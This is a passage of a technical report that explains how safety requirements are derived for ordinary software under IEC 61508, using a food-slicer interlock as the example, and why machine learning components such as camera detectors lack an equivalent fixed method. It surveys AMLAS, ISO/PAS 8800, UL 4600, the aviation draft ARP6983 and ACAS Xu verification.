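# Setting safety requirements for machine learning when no fixed method exists

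## What safety requirements are and how they are set for ordinary software

A safety requirement states what a system or one of its parts must do, or how rarely it may fail, so that the risk of harm stays acceptable. Engineers write such requirements for railway signals, chemical plants, aircraft, infusion pumps and factory machines, and many of them concern software. For ordinary software, which programmers write line by line, engineers follow published standards for deriving requirements from dangers and for producing evidence that the software meets them. Machine learning (ML), in which a computer derives its behaviour from data, fits those standards badly. Many safety engineers therefore hold that each ML system needs its own reasoned case, and *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET),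 reports no general agreement on what process would be enough to assure the safety of AI. Judging that view requires knowing how the older methods work and why people trust them.

### The basic terms, on one machine

A food factory might use a machine that slices vegetables. A belt carries the vegetables to a rotating blade behind a hinged guard, and an operator opens the guard several times a shift to clear a jam.

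University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* defines a hazard as a condition of a system from which a sequence of ordinary events and actions can lead to an accident. On the slicer, the hazard is a blade that still turns while the guard is open. An operator who reaches in for a stuck carrot, as operators do every day, could lose a finger. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide to safety terms that the IET follows, defines a hazard more broadly as a "potential source of harm", which would include the blade itself. York's narrower definition is more useful for writing requirements, because a designer can forbid a condition but cannot build a slicer without a blade. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

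Two requirements follow from this hazard: the blade must stop within one second whenever the guard opens, and there must be a limit on how often that protection may fail. IEC (2005), an overview from the International Electrotechnical Commission, the worldwide standards body for electrical technology, calls the first a safety function requirement and the second a safety integrity requirement.

Verification means checking that the machine meets its requirements, for example by timing the blade and finding that it stops in 0.8 seconds. Validation of requirements means checking that the requirements themselves are right, in this case by asking whether one second is short enough, given how fast a hand travels from the guard to the blade. The slicer could pass every verification test and still injure people if one second is too long. The full phrase "validation of requirements" is clearer than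 "validation" alone, because IEC's main safety standard also has a phase called "overall safety validation", which comes after installation.

All these checks hold for an operating domain, the conditions in which the machine is meant to work. For the slicer, these might be indoor use between 5 and 35 degrees, with trained adult staff and a wash-down every night. If the factory moves the slicer to an unheated shed, the old evidence may no longer apply.

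Now suppose the maker adds a camera to detect hands in the feed opening, which stays open even when the guard is shut. Unlike checking the guard switch, recognising a hand in every glove and posture is a task programmers could hardly write rules for, so the maker has a computer learn it from example images. The part of the machine whose behaviour is learned from data is called an ML component, and the trained model is its core.

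### One safety function under IEC 61508

The switch, the controller that reads it, and the brake together form an interlock. The general standard for such systems is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508. IEC published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010. Voting on a third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's listing (2026). Some industries have their own standards based on IEC 61508, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62061 for machinery.

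The work begins with the hazard analysis, which has already produced the turning blade behind an open guard. Next comes an estimate of the risk. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the slicer runs 2,000 hours a year, that one dangerous failure of the interlock in ten injures somebody before the staff notice it, and that the factory will tolerate one such injury in 10,000 machine-years. If λ is the number of dangerous failures per hour, then

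2,000 × λ × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁴ per year, so λ ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is one dangerous failure in two million hours, or a thousand years of running for a single machine.

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, usually shortened to SIL, with level 4 the most demanding. There are two scales. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the difference. If a function has to act no more than once a year, engineers state its chance of failing on each demand. If it acts more often, or all the time, they state a failure rate per hour. The bands are these:

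| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

O'Sullivan's *Safety integrity levels*, an article for Ireland's engineering institution, gives the same figures. The lower limits of level 4 also match those in IEC's own text, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. HSE's page gives 10⁻⁶ for the low-demand limit, which conflicts with the standard it describes, so this report uses IEC's figure. IEC says the limits reflect what designers can currently achieve for relatively complex systems. The slicer's guard opens several times a shift, so the right-hand column applies, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ falls in level 2.

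Many engineers reach a level without this arithmetic. In the chart that O'Sullivan describes, the analyst grades four things: how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the event is. The result ranges from "no safety requirements" to level 4, with one further outcome for risks that a single electronic system cannot adequately control.

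The designer then divides the target among the parts. The interlock fails if any one of its parts fails, so their failure rates are added. A switch at 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a controller at 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a motor cut-out with brake at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ add up to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, just within the target. For wear and breakage, these rates can be estimated from the failure data that makers of switches and relays have on parts in service.

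The controller must also meet a rule about the share of its failures that are either harmless or caught by the machine's own diagnostics. If it fails 10⁻⁶ times an hour in total, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ of those failures are dangerous and undetected, the share is 80 per cent. In O'Sullivan's tables, a single device with that share qualifies for level 2 if its behaviour is well defined and there is enough failure data from the field. A device without such data qualifies only for level 1. The slicer's controller is programmable and new, so it needs more engineering to reach level 2. The designer must either add a second controller, so that one fault cannot disable the interlock, or improve the diagnostics until the share passes 90 per cent.

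Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. It fails because of a mistake that was there from the start, which engineers call a systematic fault. Parts catalogues do not list failure rates for such faults. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, describes them as errors of specification and design that cause a failure under, for instance, a particular combination of inputs. If the slicer's code does not check the guard switch while the belt is reversing, every slicer of that model has the fault, and the failure will occur whenever someone opens the guard while the belt is reversing.

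IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults by prescribing how people work. Its software part covers development from a written specification through design, coding, module tests and integration tests to a final check against the specification. A binding annex, retained in IEC's 2025 draft of that part, guides the choice of techniques. The demands, including those for testing, grow with the level. Suppose one line of the controller's code cuts the power if the guard is open or the emergency stop is pressed. Two tests, one with the guard shut and the button not pressed and one with only the guard open, exercise both outcomes of that line, but code that mishandles the button could pass both. Some projects at the higher levels apply a stricter criterion, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes a third test, with the guard shut and the button pressed,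 which would reveal the mistake.

At the end, the maker has a file for an assessor containing the hazard analysis, the calculation that gave level 2, the failure data for the parts, the specification, and the test records. IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but the standard still allows a developer who has met all its requirements to claim the target failure rate for the function. Nobody has observed the slicer's software for two million hours to confirm that rate. "Level 2 software" means software developed using the methods the standard assigns to level 2.

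### What makes a method fixed

A fixed method, then, is a procedure agreed in advance that yields safety requirements from a description of the system, and whose correct use people accept as sufficient. It has three parts:

- an agreed criterion of acceptable risk, such as one injury in 10,000 machine-years;
- a rule for passing requirements down from the whole system to its components, such as the level chart and the sum of failure rates;
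- an agreed view of what evidence suffices, such as test records of a stated thoroughness.

By this definition IEC 61508 is incomplete on its own. IEC says that the standard does not set a level for any particular function or prescribe a method for finding one. Slides from IEC (2022) define a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context on the basis of society's current values. An electrical committee cannot settle what those values allow. British practice adds a test of whether further risk reduction is reasonably practicable. Industries and companies supply what the standard leaves out. HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)* describes a way of assigning levels to the control functions of machines. The committee for IEC 62061 accepted this method for an annex to its standard. The annex is advisory, but it gives a slicer maker a procedure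 that others in the trade will recognise. HSE also says that most major companies have developed internal standards relating the integrity of a system to the risk reduction it must provide.

A committee can choose a risk criterion quickly if its members agree, and the rule for dividing a failure rate is mostly arithmetic. The agreed view of evidence took far longer to develop. IEC bases its rules for systematic faults on "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry". Industry has had decades to gain that experience, since HSE's guidance on programmable electronics in safety-related applications dates from 1987, eleven years before the first edition of IEC 61508. Over those decades engineers built many interlocks, saw how they failed, and revised their lists of techniques.

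This is weaker support than the table of failure rates suggests, because it doesn't rest on a measured link between a given technique and a given number of failures per hour. But a record of what worked before is still a fair guide, since the next guard interlock will have much the same switches as earlier ones and the same kinds of mistake in its code. How far that record applies depends on how closely a new system resembles the old ones, so the question has to be asked again for a trained model.

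### Prescribed techniques and stated goals

A safety rule can be prescriptive or goal-based. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, such as fitting two guard switches of different design or testing every branch of the code. A goal-based rule specifies the result, such as that nobody can touch a moving blade, and lets the maker choose the means. The maker then has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

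An inspector can check a prescriptive rule quickly, and two inspectors will usually agree. But rule-writers can prescribe only what they already know works. A goal-based rule can cover technology that nobody had thought of when it was written, but the maker must then supply the reasoning that a standard would otherwise provide, and someone competent must judge it.

In practice the two approaches mix. According to the IET, British authorities expect a demonstration, where necessary, that a system is safe. For well-established technologies this normally means conforming to standards and recognised codes of practice. Where there are none, a developer can argue from first principles, and the IET recommends precaution if the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. The slicer's maker would therefore cite the machinery standard for the guard interlock but would have to make its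 own safety argument for the camera. IEC's draft third edition (2025) also combines the two approaches, since a developer may use a safety case to show that a product meets the standard's own requirements.

### How engineers train and score a model

The camera's model is supervised, meaning that it learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Engineers collect images of the feed opening, label each one "hand" or "no hand", and run a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on those images mostly match the labels. They then test it on labelled images kept out of training, because a model can do well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones.

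Here are invented results for 10,000 test images, 200 of which show a hand:

| | Model reports a hand | Model reports no hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand present | 190 | 10 |
| No hand present | 40 | 9,760 |

The 10 missed hands are false negatives, and the 40 false alarms are false positives. Recall is the share of real hands that the model found, 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent. Precision is the share of its reports that were right, 190 out of 230, or about 83 per cent.

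The overall share of correct answers, 99.5 per cent, is higher than either recall or precision but nearly useless here, because a model that never reported a hand would score 98 per cent. For the slicer, a false negative can lead to a lost finger, while a false positive stops the line unnecessarily. Engineers can usually change the confidence threshold for reporting a hand to reduce one kind of error, but the other then becomes more common. With a lower threshold, the model might miss only 4 hands but raise 160 false alarms, giving 98 per cent recall and 55 per cent precision. This setting is safer only if the operators don't tire of the stoppages and tape over the camera.

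Neither score is a failure rate like those in IEC's bands. Recall is a proportion of test images, while the interlock's target was a number of dangerous failures per hour of work. To convert recall into a failure rate, an engineer would have to know how often hands enter the opening, whether the model tends to miss the same hand in successive images, and how closely the test images resemble conditions in the factory.

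## Whether a fixed method exists for machine learning today

Many safety engineers believe that no accepted procedure connects a model's test scores, such as the recall of the slicer's camera, with a target failure rate. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes ML as a technology with "no established practice for safety" and says its developers must therefore explain to regulators and others how they made a system safe enough. Engineers who hold this view give three reasons. They cannot fully define what many models have to recognise, no rule converts a tolerable accident rate into a tolerable error rate for a model, and industry has too little experience of ML in safety roles to say which test results should satisfy an assessor.

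In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a literature survey from the University of York, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) gather much of the research behind these complaints. They cover specification, variable conditions, traceability, data and metrics, along with newer demands such as explainability. They also criticise AMLAS and SACE, York's two processes for assuring autonomous systems, which Hawkins helped to write.

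### Concepts without a full definition

The requirement on the slicer's guard switch is complete because the contact is either open or closed, and the designer can list what the controller must do in each case. The camera is required to detect a hand in the feed opening, but nobody has written down which images count as showing a hand. A gloved hand surely counts, but a sleeve with no fingers showing, or two fingertips at the edge of the picture, may or may not. In practice, the answer depends on what the people who labelled the training images happened to think.

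Shahbeigi and Hawkins use the example of a car that must detect pedestrians. They call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept and point out that ordinary software works with fixed definitions, while a model takes its definition from data. The stability of that definition depends on the labellers. The survey cites an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. If labels for hands were that unstable, the slicer's test results would mean very little, because a model that reproduced the first set of labels perfectly would appear wrong on about one image in five when scored against the second.

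The 81 per cent figure does not apply directly to spotting a hand, because labelling a web page probably depends more on taste. Kulesza and colleagues also built a labelling tool that made people more consistent, so careful working practice can reduce the problem. But the experiment does show that a dataset is a poor substitute for a definition, because the people who make it can change their own definition as they go.

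Engineers can write part of a definition. The survey describes a proposal by Salay and Czarnecki to specify whatever can be specified and leave the rest open. A specification might describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe, or limit a pedestrian's height so that detecting one four metres tall must be an error, regardless of the image. But nobody has established when a partial specification covers enough. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call that question challenging and expect monitoring during operation to compensate for what the specification leaves out.

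Robustness raises a similar difficulty. A detector that works in sunshine must also work in rain, for example, but the survey found no accepted formal definition of this property. Computer vision researchers mostly study image noise, hidden objects and deliberate tampering, while language researchers study typing errors and slang. Hu and colleagues proposed using human performance as the standard, so that if a human driver can still recognise an object in a distorted image, the model should too. This comes closer to a fixed rule than most of the survey's other proposals, because a laboratory can measure what people recognise. But it covers only the distortions that somebody thought to test, and helps little where human sight is too poor for the task, as in thick fog.

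Standards for ordinary software also require each requirement to be traceable to the code that meets it. On the slicer, an assessor can find the line that cuts the power when the guard opens. The camera's model has no such line, because each answer is produced by a very large number of values adjusted during training. Aravantinos and Diehl suggested that the dataset, the network's structure and the training settings should replace detailed software requirements, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins want more detail before judging whether that would work.

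Part of the survey's explanation is overstated. The survey attributes poor traceability to models that keep updating themselves, and incomplete specification to their "non-deterministic nature". But engineers can freeze a model after training, so that it no longer updates and normally gives the same answer to the same image. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two aerospace standards bodies on a draft standard for ML in aviation, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Freezing a model makes it easier to test but doesn't restore the trail from requirement to design. The presentation lists that missing trail among the reasons aviation needs a new standard.

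### From a tolerable accident rate to a model's score

For the guard interlock, simple arithmetic converted one injury in 10,000 machine-years into a failure rate for the switch, the controller and the brake. Paterson and colleagues work through an equivalent ML example, in which a self-driving car's camera must recognise stop signs.

The analysis begins with the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that people would accept. The suggested benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this number by the number of signs a car meets in 1,000 miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many successive frames, so the engineers work out how many of those frames must contain a detection for the car to stop in time. That depends on the frame rate, the logic that triggers braking, the car's top speed and its worst braking performance.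 The resulting requirement is that the detector find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

The paper lists what goes into the 95 per cent but gives no formula for it, and a small calculation shows why a general formula would be hard to supply. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the car will stop if it detects the sign in at least one of ten frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

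0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³, or one sign in ten trillion.

Another model might find 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never find the twentieth, perhaps because its paint has faded or a branch hangs across it. This model also detects signs in 95 per cent of frames, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20. Both models meet the requirement. Engineers can tell which kind they have only by studying the model's errors on the roads where it will be used.

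Paterson and colleagues then translate the detector's requirements into mean average precision (mAP), a score that ML developers use. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of signs found, the share of reports that are right, and how well the boxes drawn around the signs fit. They require at least 0.90. On the usual definition of mAP, a model that found 90 per cent of the signs, with well-fitting boxes and no false alarms, would score 0.90 and pass. It would also miss the sign in 10 per cent of frames, twice what the detector's requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues warn elsewhere that a single value can rarely represent safe performance. They also say that a team must justify its threshold by showing that the detector's requirements are met, but the threshold in their worked example fails that check, even though it looks plausible.

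Recall has the same weakness. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite work by Berry showing that recall does not determine whether a model is safe, because the harm depends on where the errors occur. Missing a speed limit sign on an empty road matters less than missing one in traffic. Herd and Burton propose adjusting such scores for the size of the test sample, how much of the operating domain the data cover, and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. These adjustments make them more conservative, but an engineer would still have to connect the scores to an accident rate.

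Specialists disagree about how far safety differs from performance. SAE International & EUROCAE describe safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety claims from performance claims because safety depends on the surrounding system and on where people use it. The positions are closer than they sound, because the aviation draft still requires a hazard assessment of the aircraft's functions, and system-level requirements guide the model's performance. If engineers have chosen the thresholds well, the model only has to meet them to be safe enough for its role. Both positions therefore depend on someone choosing the thresholds, and neither includes a general rule for choosing them.

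### Too little experience to say what evidence suffices

IEC's rules for software faults rest on decades of practice with similar equipment. ML had no comparable record when Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reported on TIGARS, a British and Japanese project, in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They concluded that engineers could not rely on standards for ML components in vehicles, and that the best available testing and verification techniques were too immature to support claims about how such components behave. They thought it might be impossible to verify some vision models against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

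The project's own trials help to explain that judgement. The team tested the automatic speed control of a golf cart fitted with an object detector called YOLO, both on a simulated street and in a laboratory, where the cart ran on rollers in front of printed panels representing cars and people. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in the laboratory YOLO often classified the car panel as a bed, apparently because of the white space around the picture, and sometimes mistook other equipment for a fridge. The cart also failed to detect some obstacles in the camera's blind spot, and after a single brake command it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. None of these problems appeared in the simulation, but its timing varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly.

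An assessor who saw only the simulation results would have missed all of this. But the laboratory results are not clearly a better guide, because YOLO might have easily recognised a real car, which has no white border. Engineers who have built many interlocks know roughly what a bench test predicts about performance in a factory. The TIGARS team had no such knowledge, and they left open how to combine simulation with other evidence.

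Road testing cannot easily fill the gap. Bloomfield and colleagues quote an estimate that self-driving vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Even aggressive test programmes would take tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

Techniques have improved since then, but some of the same limits remain. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined range, can now show for some models that a small change to an image will not change the answer. Paterson and colleagues report that such proofs still do not scale to many industrial networks. They add that the changes that are easiest to analyse mathematically may matter little for safety. Proof that a model tolerates a slight alteration to every pixel is little evidence that it can recognise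 a sign partly hidden by a branch.

Methods for assessing data are no more settled. Many researchers want safety datasets to be correct, sufficient and consistent, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins object that these words are subjective without a standard of comparison. They found one study that tried to supply one. In it, Barzamini and Rahimi collected the concepts that belong to a subject and their variations, looked for them in the data, and used the discrepancy to measure the dataset's quality. Nuclear regulators have likewise reported little established good practice for AI.

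### AMLAS and SACE

The two York processes are the most direct attempts to organise this work. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system in eight stages. In the first four, the developer defines the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios, decides how the system should operate safely, and passes requirements down through the levels of the design. The later stages cover the design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification.

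AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, applies once a requirement has been assigned to an ML component. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, without large language models in mind. Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with blanks for the project to fill in. The requirements pattern includes the claim that the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's. The team must support this claim with validation results and explain why its validation method was adequate.

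Shahbeigi and Hawkins find AMLAS valuable for clarifying what a developer has to demonstrate, but they also find that neither process gives detailed guidance on how to define and structure a model's requirements, which criteria to assess them by, or how to show their link to higher-level requirements. The stop-sign case supports the finding about missing guidance. AMLAS offers two common ways to validate the 0.90 threshold, which are review by domain experts and simulation of a car whose detector just meets the requirements. The project team has to decide which experts to ask, which traffic situations to simulate and what result would count against the threshold.

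### What the standards committees have produced

Committees in several industries have written, or are writing, documents that could supply these missing details.

For road vehicles, the main candidate is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard. The August 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on deriving safety requirements for AI, which covers how to define the range of inputs, restrict output errors and choose metrics. An annex analyses the gaps for ML in ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics. The draft leaves the threshold for engineers to design, and it discusses the role of qualitative arguments alongside numerical targets. A car maker can therefore use an organised process to set a figure for its pedestrian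 detector, but still has to defend that figure in its own assurance argument. ISO (2026) lists a proposed first part on definitions and concepts among its new projects for February 2026, which suggests that the committee is still working on the basic vocabulary.

Outside road vehicles, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it informs readers but imposes no requirements. It includes an example classification of AI technology by how well existing safety methods fit. The first class covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards. The second covers AI for which those standards fall short, but engineers can name additional methods that would give enough confidence. The third covers AI for which nobody can yet name such methods. The classification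 is useful because it shows that whether a method exists depends on the technology, but a project team still has to decide which class its model belongs to.

The committee is turning this material into requirements in a successor, TS 22440. The rationale for the project, published by the British standards body BSI, is that existing cross-industry safety standards "do not comprehensively address requirements for AI safety-critical systems". ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements in May 2024, and the German standards body DIN describes that part as a companion to existing functional safety standards. According to ISO/IEC, comments on a committee draft of another part, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

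UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving products, instead requires a safety case and lists at length the hazards, faults and arguments that the case must consider. It was a draft under ballot when the TIGARS team described it, and its publisher issued the first edition later in 2020 and a third in 2023. An assessor can check whether the developer has dealt with every item, but the standard sets no pass mark for how safely the vehicle must drive. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), guidance from a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, also leaves some criteria open to interpretation. It acknowledges that it sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that it can apply across industries, and it expects users to describe and justify how they have interpreted them.

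Aviation has gone furthest towards a fixed method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its second guidance paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets objectives for learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that the developer has controlled errors in the data and the training. EASA's notice *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. EASA had therefore set objectives before settling how applicants could meet them.

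SAE and EUROCAE are writing the detailed process in a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It divides the work into objectives whose number and rigour depend on how badly a failure would affect safety. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Aviation grades functions from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. Level C covers functions whose failure would be serious but would not normally threaten the aircraft, and developers may not use the new standard for anything above that level. SAE and EUROCAE say this limit guards against the uncertainties that come with a new technology.

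SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE invited more until mid-September in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's list of deliverables gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union's AI Act could create something close to a fixed method by law. Under Article 40, a provider of a high-risk system who follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Correct use of the standard would then count as sufficient until someone showed otherwise. But the Act leaves providers to define the central values, the "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose" against which their systems must be tested. A harmonised standard could supply figures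 for a narrow class of products, but one that covers everything from recruitment software to medical devices can do little more than prescribe a process. Cars and aircraft, the subject of most of the research described here, fall largely outside these requirements because they have their own approval laws.

The table gives the position of each candidate by late 2026, with the last dated step where a document is still in preparation.

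| Candidate | Status | What it fixes | What it leaves to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS and SACE | Published and in use | The stages of work and, in AMLAS, the argument patterns | The thresholds, and the criteria for judging requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published December 2024; a part on definitions proposed in February 2026 | A workflow for deriving requirements; the need for an assurance argument | The metrics, the thresholds and their defence |
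| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | Shared terms and an example classification of AI | Everything binding, since it is a report |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on the draft examples closed April 2026 | Requirements on processes, methods and architectures, once published | The risk target, which comes from the safety standard used with it |
| UL 4600 (self-driving products) | Third edition 2023 | The topics that a safety case must cover | The measure of acceptable safety and the strength of the evidence |
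| EASA guidance | Second paper March 2024 | Objectives for learning assurance | Much of the means of meeting them |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (aviation) | Draft; latest listed target 31 December 2026 | Objectives scaled to the effect of a failure, up to level C | Model-specific thresholds; everything above level C |
| Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act | In preparation | A legal presumption of conformity, once listed | Probably most thresholds, unless a standard covers one product type |

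### The case that the process is already fixed

A reader of the slicer interlock example could object that ML is being held to a stricter test than ordinary software has passed. Under IEC 61508, too, others set the tolerable risk, and the inference from "we used the level 2 techniques" to "this function meets the level 2 failure rate" rests on convention. If a general process whose values are set for each application counts as a fixed method there, AMLAS should count too. Its six stages are the same for a stop-sign detector and a medical scanner. Paterson and colleagues report applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins list several studies that have used it.

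A developer can take the order of work, the list of documents and the outline of the safety argument from AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 instead of starting from scratch. The developer still has to set the values in those documents for each project, since a stop-sign detector for a slow shuttle bus needs a shorter range than one for a fast car.

AMLAS differs from IEC 61508 in what a developer gains by following the process correctly. An assessor who accepts IEC 61508 does not ask the slicer's maker why the prescribed techniques are enough. A team that completes every stage of AMLAS has a safety case, but the assessor must still decide whether 95 per cent of frames and a score of 0.90 are the right figures. Two competent teams that start from the same tolerable risk and pattern of use will calculate the same failure rate for the interlock. For the detector, one team might arrive at 0.90 and the other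 at 0.97, each with a written justification and a favourable review, and AMLAS has no rule to show which is wrong.

This could change with experience. Paterson and colleagues recall that when ordinary software spread quickly into safety roles, engineers also turned to safety cases as the best approach. More prescriptive lists of techniques gained acceptance as people learned which ones worked. On that view, the case-by-case approach is a stage in a new technology's development, and experience with AMLAS could inform the thresholds in a later standard. Perception models may not follow the same course, however. Guard switches are much alike, but a detector's errors depend on its training data and surroundings, so a threshold that worked well on British roads may be a poor guide for Indian ones.

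### ACAS Xu and the value of a full specification

Some neural networks escape most of these difficulties. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance what the aircraft should do in a very large number of encounters with another aircraft and stored the results in tables. The tables take up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

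These networks have what the slicer's camera lacks, a complete statement of the right answer. The input is seven quantities, among them the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the two speeds, and each has a known range. The output is a choice among five advisories: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Other equipment has already detected the intruder, so nobody has to define what an aircraft looks like. If T is the table, N the network and D the set of all permitted inputs, the strictest requirement on the network is simply

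N(x) = T(x) for every x in D.

A project might relax the requirement that the network match the tables near the boundary between two advisories, where either would be safe, but it can state the relaxation just as precisely. It also avoids the awkward conversion from an accident rate to a score, because engineers have already judged the safety of the tables and their judgment applies to a network that matches them.

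The evidence can also be stronger. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that proves or disproves a statement about every input in a region, whereas a test tries only a sample. For the networks they checked, the program proved that the network never advises "no turn needed" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For another property, it found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, later proposed a hybrid that keeps part of the original tables as a fallback for regions where the networks are unreliable.

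A fixed criterion can work for a neural network, so the broad claim that no such criterion exists for machine learning is too strong. But the approach needs a trusted reference and a network small enough to analyse. ACAS Xu has seven inputs, whereas Paterson and colleagues count more than six million values in a single high-definition video frame. There is also no reference table showing which frames contain a hand.

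Whether an ML system has an earlier method to use as its specification depends on why engineers chose ML. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives two reasons for using ML in aviation. It can address problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility, and it can perform some functions more efficiently. When a network replaces a trusted but bulky calculation for efficiency, its developers can use the old calculation as the specification. Developers of a network that sees through fog have no such starting point, because engineers chose ML for that task when they lacked a conventional solution.

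### Which parts are settled, and for which systems

The criterion of acceptable risk depends least on the technology. Where an industry has agreed on one, it applies whether a relay, a program or a neural network performs the function. Designers of large airliners work to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and using ML does not relax it. The criterion for self-driving cars is less settled. Paterson and colleagues give the example of comparing the car with a careful and competent driver, but engineers would still have to turn that comparison into a number before they could divide it among components.

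There is a settled method for deriving an ML component's safety requirements from those of the whole system. Hazard analysis and arithmetic can establish how often a car may miss a stop sign or how often the slicer may overlook a hand. Within the component, a general method exists only where the model copies a trusted function, as in ACAS Xu. For perception, each team has to study how its own model's errors cluster and use the findings to justify a required score.

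Agreement on evidence is the weakest of the three. It is achievable for small networks with a complete specification, because a proof that covers every input leaves an assessor little to dispute except the proof tool and the original tables. For frozen, supervised models in aircraft functions up to level C, ARP6983 could provide agreement once SAE and EUROCAE publish it and the aviation authorities accept it. There is no such prospect yet for models in more critical aircraft functions, or for most models that interpret images of roads, patients or factory floors. The slicer's maker can take the failure target from IEC 61508 and the order of work from AMLAS, but it has to make its own case that the camera's test results meet that target.

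## Describing the use and finding the hazards

A team that has to make its own safety case for an ML system starts by describing where the system will work and what it will do there, because the hazards depend on both. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that a care robot in a retirement home may have different hazards from a physically identical robot in a factory. The slicer's camera needs only a short description, because it watches one opening from one angle. A machine that moves among people needs a longer one. One example is a robot that engineers at the University of York have been developing to deliver small packages around an office building.

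### Writing the operating domain

Car makers call the operating domain an operational design domain. The SAE J3016 standard defines it as the conditions in which a vehicle, or one of its features, is designed to function. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, these include restrictions on surroundings, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *SACE*, the manual for York's whole-system process, also calls for a list of what the machine does without human help. The office robot cannot load its own packages, for instance, so the description has to include the people who load it.

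Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, kept their first description of the robot's domain short. The robot would run for part of a normal working day, keep out of stairways and toilets, and move among rooms and corridors with walls, floors and doors. From there, a team can go through the attributes and ask whether each is fixed or variable and what it affects. An extract might look like this, with some invented entries:

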